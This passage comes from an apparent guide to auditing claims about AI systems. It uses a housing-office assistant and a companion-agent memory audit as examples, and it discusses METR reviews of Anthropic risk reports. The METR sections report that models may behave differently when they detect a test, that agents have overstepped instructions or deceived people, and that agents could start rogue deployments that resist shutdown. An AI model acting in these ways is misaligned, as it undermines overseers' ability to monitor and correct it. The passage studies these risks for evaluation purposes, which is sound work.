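The second housing office's estimate of 1% wrong decisions and the 3% found in its sample were meant to measure the same thing. In many simpler disagreements, the figures measure different things and nobody has noticed. The auditor should check for this before she decides which source to believe.

### The order of checks

Suppose the auditor at the first housing office has several figures for tenants with two payslips. The assistant left out the second payslip in 30 of her 100 test applications. Her scanner, after correction, puts the rate in the logs at 8% of drafts. The office reports 2.5%. She also watched caseworkers handle 20 drafts with this mistake, and they corrected 19. She asks four questions, in this order:

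1. Do the figures concern the same version? The office replaced its model on July 1, and the test copy runs the new one. The logs cover both. The assistant left out the payslip in 2% of drafts before the change and 14% after it, so she should compare her tests with the 14%.
2. Do they cover the same population? In all her test applications, both payslips came from one employer. Only 40% of the real applications with two payslips are like that. Since July the assistant has failed on 29% of those and 4% of the others, which makes 14% overall. The tests (30%) and the logs (29%) now agree.
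3. Do they use the same definition of failure? The office counts letters with missing income, after caseworkers have corrected the drafts, from April to September. Counted that way, her own figure is 2.4%.
4. Did watching or testing change anyone's behaviour? A fall from 8% of drafts to 2.4% of letters means that caseworkers normally correct about 70% of these mistakes. At that rate, they would correct 19 or more out of 20 less than 1% of the time. They were probably more careful because she was there.

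Every figure was accurate, but only for what it measured. An average of them would have described nothing.

The question about behaviour comes last because it is the easiest to abuse. The auditor can usually answer the other three from dated records. But an operator can dismiss almost any bad test result by saying that the test was artificial, and an auditor can dismiss almost any good result by saying that the model had detected the test. Either explanation needs supporting evidence, such as logs from before the visit.

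Sometimes real use provides that evidence. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of the alignment tests. It still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, and said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable, though a few weeks without a major incident is weak evidence against harm that nobody would notice.

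Disagreements that come from measuring different populations can be hard to resolve even with good data. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

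Unreleased models also matter, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) One could argue from public models alone that there was a single jump and otherwise no change of pace, but he thinks that argument fails once Anthropic's internal models are included. Someone who has seen only public models may therefore disagree with someone who has seen both, without either having made a mistake.

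If a gap remains after all four checks, the auditor weighs the sources by how directly each bears on the claim and how much she can trust it. If she still can't explain the gap, she should report both figures.

### Sources that share an origin

A manager, a monthly performance report and a press release may all give 2.5% as the share of letters with missing income. If the figure came from the same dashboard in all three cases, the auditor has one source.

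Counting it three times would make her far too confident. Suppose she starts with even odds that a fault exists, and a source is four times as likely to report the fault if it exists as if it doesn't. One report raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. A second, independent source of the same quality raises them to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the second source copied the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1. So she should trace each figure back to the record where it first appeared.

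Outside reviews can have the same problem. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Reviewers can find weak reasoning this way, but where they accept a fact from the report, readers still have only Anthropic's word for it.

### Which evidence decides which claim

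The form of a claim determines what can settle it.

| Claim | What can settle it | What can't |
|---|---|---|
| "It never happens" | One genuine record of it happening refutes the claim | A large number of clean records, if others are missing |
| "It happens in fewer than 0.1% of cases" | A representative sample that is large enough | A striking case, or the failure rate in hand-picked tests |
| "It cannot happen" | One success refutes it; support needs tests strong enough to have found a failure, or a design that rules it out | A history without incidents |
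| "The safeguard runs every time" | Complete logs, checked against the software | The policy, or users' impressions |
| "Users feel understood" | The users | The logs |

If a record seems to refute a claim that something never happens, the auditor has to make sure it is a real counterexample. An approval with no recorded review might come from a staff training exercise, or the review might be stored under another case number.

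The hardest claim to support is that a system cannot do something. Suppose the office says that the assistant can't put one tenant's details into another's letter. The auditor could have an engineer build ten test copies of the assistant, each with a different leak of this kind hidden in it. If her tests find only six of the leaks, a clean result on the real system is weak evidence, because the same tests missed the other four. The assistant's design can offer better support. If its account can open only one tenant's file at a time and keeps nothing between cases, she can check those settings directly, and her conclusion holds until someone changes them.

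### The companion-agent audit

*Where the Evidence Lives* (Ikeda and Ishikawa, 2026) audits claims that an AI agent, Lita, made about itself. Lita is a chat companion that starts conversations on its own. Ikeda and Ishikawa, who work for the Japanese company Mamezo, built Lita and ran it for about a month with nine colleagues. The audit was therefore first-party, but outsiders with the same access could use the same method.

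Lita had three layers of long-term memory. The first stored facts about each user, the second stored observations about the user's habits and interests, and the third stored a "self-narrative" of Lita's observations about itself. In the last two layers, the software was supposed to merge new entries with similar old ones and raise the entry's confidence score from 0.3 to 0.4, then to 0.5, and so on. Repeated observations would become established and one-off observations would drop out.

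The audit had five steps:

1. Turn the agent's description of itself into separate claims. A language model drafted seven statements from the self-narrative, such as "sensitive to sound and rhythm", and Ikeda revised them.
2. Decide what would establish each claim and where that evidence would be: in the agent's behaviour, in the user or in the machinery.
3. Compare the users' ratings with the write logs (the records of everything saved to memory) and the source code.
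4. If a mechanism never ran, replay the logs to estimate what it would have done.
5. Give each claim a verdict, and report how reliable the measurements were.

The logs contained 839 writes to memory. All 253 facts had survived, and Lita had retrieved 39 of them more than once. In the other two layers, 586 writes had produced no merges. Every entry still had a confidence of 0.3.

The cause was in the source code. The software counted two entries as similar if they had at least three words in common, and it identified words by splitting the text at spaces. The entries were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words, so the software treated each entry as one long word and no two entries could pass the test. The developers had also written a weekly consolidation step for the self-narrative, but nothing in the deployed code started it.

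Lita kept chatting fluently. But because every confidence score was equal, the software deleted the oldest entries whenever a store was full. It lost 73.6% of its observations about users, and tended to lose the largest share for those who talked most. It kept 12 of 61 observations about the most talkative user and 10 of 15 about the least talkative.

### Supported, contradicted, unresolved

Ikeda and Ishikawa used three verdicts. The ratings in the table are percentages of the scale, so 50% is the midpoint.

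| Claim | Users' rating | What the records show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lita is sensitive to sound | 72.2% | Words about sound in 18.2% of the messages it initiated, against 3.5% of users' messages | Supported |
| It remembered past conversations | 66.7% | All 253 facts kept | Supported |
| It understood my interests | 50.0% | Merging never ran; most observations lost | Accumulation contradicted; understanding by other routes unresolved |
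| It changes through its conversations | 1 of 9 users agreed | Neither merging nor weekly consolidation ran | Designed mechanism contradicted; change by other routes unresolved |
| It finds unusual meaning in small things | 80.6% | Not audited | Unresolved |

Users rated Lita's recall above the midpoint, and recall came from the layer that worked, so this rating doesn't show that they believed in a memory that didn't exist. The middling score for understanding their interests is more worrying. Users could notice when Lita recalled or failed to recall something, but they could not see that it had discarded hundreds of observations.

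The split verdicts are worth copying, because "contradicted" alone would have claimed more than the evidence supports. The logs and code prove that Lita's memory did not accumulate as designed, but not that Lita understood nothing, since the software still passed the surviving 26.4% of observations to the model.

A finding of "unresolved" always includes a reason, so that readers can distinguish a claim that nobody checked from one that the evidence couldn't settle. The second kind is sometimes unavoidable. The replay, for example, can't settle whether fixing the bug would have been enough. Ikeda and Ishikawa had a language model decide which of the 184 self-narrative entries repeated earlier ones. It merged one entry when asked whether the two reported the same specific discovery, and 47 (25.5%) when asked whether the new entry added anything about Lita. Two people then labelled 100 pairs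 using the second question and agreed on 58, hardly better than chance (a kappa of 0.02). Correcting the model's errors against the human labels raised the estimate to between 37.5% and 63%, depending on whose labels the researchers used. A repaired Lita would also have written different entries from those in the replay.

The evidence about the software is strong because it doesn't depend on how many people used Lita. The evidence about users is weak:

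- The nine users were the researchers' colleagues, and for seven of them a typical session lasted under five minutes. Some low ratings may just reflect how little they had talked to Lita.
- With so few people, the 95% interval for the recall rating runs from 50.0% to 81.5%, so even "above the midpoint" is uncertain.
- The questionnaire was anonymous. Nobody could check whether the users whose observations Lita lost were the ones who felt misunderstood.
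- The people who labelled the pairs belonged to the research team, though they worked separately and did not see the model's answers.

Auditors of more consequential claims need to use "unresolved" with the same care. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR considered weak because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and earlier research showing that people answer such surveys inaccurately. A poorly supported conclusion may still be true, so METR's verdict is closer to "unresolved" than to "contradicted".

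A reviewer can also reach different conclusions about different claims in the same document. METR agreed with Anthropic's August report that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Writing the finding

A verdict is of little use if readers can't tell what it covers. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard list of what to disclose, based on 25 earlier works and interviews with ten experts. The list has six parts: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they evaluated it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. Throughout, auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

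Staufer and colleagues also scored 20 reports on advanced AI models, published between 2023 and 2025, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 0.86. Thirteen of the 20 scored zero on access and resources, and 17 scored zero on how the auditors were chosen and paid. They scored only what the reports disclosed, not the quality of the work. A report could get full marks for review by disclosing that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why. A careless audit could therefore have an excellent card, though readers would see some of the carelessness.

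For the first housing office, the auditor might disclose:

| Part of the finding | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Whether caseworkers review every draft on rent support; not whether the decisions are fair |
| Version | The models in use before and after July 1, with dated copies of the instructions and approval rules |
| Period | Decisions issued from April 1 to September 30 |
| Access | Read-only access to the office's logs; black-box access to the assistant |
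| Methods | Six visits, letters matched to logged reviews, 40 seeded errors |
| Refused, redacted or missing | The supplier refused to share its own logs; one branch has no log for 700 decisions |
| Confidence | High that some drafts went out unreviewed; lower for the exact share |
| End of validity | A new model, new approval rules or a large change in the kinds of application |

The auditor can then mark the claim "contradicted" and write a short finding: "On September 9 a caseworker approved a draft without opening the applicant's file, and the logs show that nobody had opened it earlier. The office issued the decision the same day." She can add how many similar cases she found in the logs and note that the count excludes the 700 unlogged decisions.

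Auditors should state their confidence in each statement separately. In the example, the auditor is certain about the caseworker's approval but much less certain about the share of unreviewed drafts. A single label for the whole report, such as "high confidence", would hide this difference.

The last row of the table corresponds to what Staufer and colleagues call obsolescence criteria, such as substantial further training of the model, changed components or use in a different setting. The document under review can also change. Anthropic gave METR a second version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report in March, and METR published a separate review of each version.

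If the auditor has seen evidence that readers can't see, she should mark the conclusions that depend on it. METR tries to do this throughout its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It also states that it did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out, which keeps readers from assuming that it approved.

Accurate wording can still mislead. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR was right, because "not yet" suggests that the figure was well below two.

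### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance, and the wording of their conclusions shows which one they reached.

For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to give an opinion directly: "In our opinion, the office's statement is correct in all material respects." For limited assurance, she does less work, often mainly asking questions and looking for odd patterns in the figures. She reports only that nothing has come to her attention to suggest that the statement is materially wrong.

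An auditor who interviewed two managers and read 20 files could honestly write that nothing had come to her attention to suggest a problem. A casual reader may think this means the same as a conclusion that the system meets the requirements, so she should say in the same paragraph how thoroughly she looked. The Digital Services Act avoids this problem for large platforms by requiring reasonable assurance.

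Neither level is a statistical confidence level, so "reasonable" does not mean 95%. The phrase "in all material respects" is hard to apply to absolute claims. If the office says that caseworkers review every draft, the auditor and the office have to agree before the audit whether one missed review in 40,000 is material. Otherwise she could give a favourable opinion on a claim she knows to be false.

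### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) applies many of these principles to a much harder question: whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The report covers the companies rather than one model, and only the period from February 16 to March 16, 2026.

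Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and supervised AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which parts of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) divides the question into means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards), and lists the evidence for each. For means, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of what their agents did at work. For motive, it relied heavily on incidents in which agents had overstepped their instructions or deceived someone, drawn from published documents, private reports by the companies and METR's own tests.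 It gave little weight to benchmarks of how models tend to behave or to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour.

METR also took into account notable absences of evidence. For example, it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something extreme to gain long-term power. The weight of such an absence depends on whether the companies would have noticed a case and told METR.

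The incidents were enough to refute any claim that agents never overstep. They were not a representative sample, so they couldn't show how often agents overstep, and METR's conclusion doesn't give a rate. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one highly robust, for example against a company's determined effort to shut it down. The second part is a claim about what the agents could not do, so it depends on whether METR's tests would have brought out the necessary abilities. The tests showed weaker performance in strategic judgement and in anticipating adversaries, which supports the claim better than a lack of incidents alone.

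METR dated its conclusion and expected that it would eventually no longer hold, because METR thought more robust rogue deployments would become much more plausible within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

METR states at the top of the report that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. This disclosure is useful, but METR itself decided what was important, and it acknowledges that the companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the report.

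### The companies' control over the evidence

The strongest criticism of the exercise comes from METR's own account of its terms. A company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved its information for the report. Companies could also redact or anonymise information they supplied. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly to protect its working relationships. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A commenter on METR's summary concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

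METR replies that it still stands by its conclusions. It says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability and that later assessments need clearer disclosure standards. It adds that, unlike in some earlier arrangements, no company had the right to approve the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response.

The reply is fair about the conclusion, since nothing suggests that METR wrote anything it didn't believe. But it doesn't address the worry about selection. If companies can leave quietly, those with the worst records have the most reason to leave. METR could reduce this problem with little effort by publishing how many companies it invited, how many started and how many finished, as medical researchers do with patients in a trial.

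Money is less of a concern because METR takes no payment for this work, though companies provide access and free use of their models. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But an evaluator that needs a company's permission to do its main work still depends on that company, even without financial ties.

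### What changed by the autumn

METR's next exercise ran from August to October 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers a single question, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

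METR also changed the form of its conclusion, giving an estimate with a range instead of a bound. It thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It also reported how much the underlying measurement depended on the choice of analysis. The main analysis gave 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, while other defensible analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Publishing that wider range is good practice, because the interval from a single analysis leaves out the uncertainty about which analysis to use.

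The biggest change was that Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from the autumn report, whereas in the spring METR could say that little of importance was missing. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

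The terms were still better than those for the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, published two weeks earlier under an older agreement. Anthropic could have vetoed that review but redacted nothing. Readers can therefore lose more information under a right to redact than under a right of veto, depending on how the company uses each right. The finding should describe both the company's rights and how it used them.

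Brinsa complains that the public got METR's verdict without the evidence. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get the report at all. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" such risks and that the field can't develop standards from judgements it can't inspect. Her argument is strongest when the evidence can be interpreted in several ways, because outside experts might read it differently from METR. It is weaker for a simple fact, such as whether a filter was switched on, which a trusted auditor can confirm without publishing the company's records.
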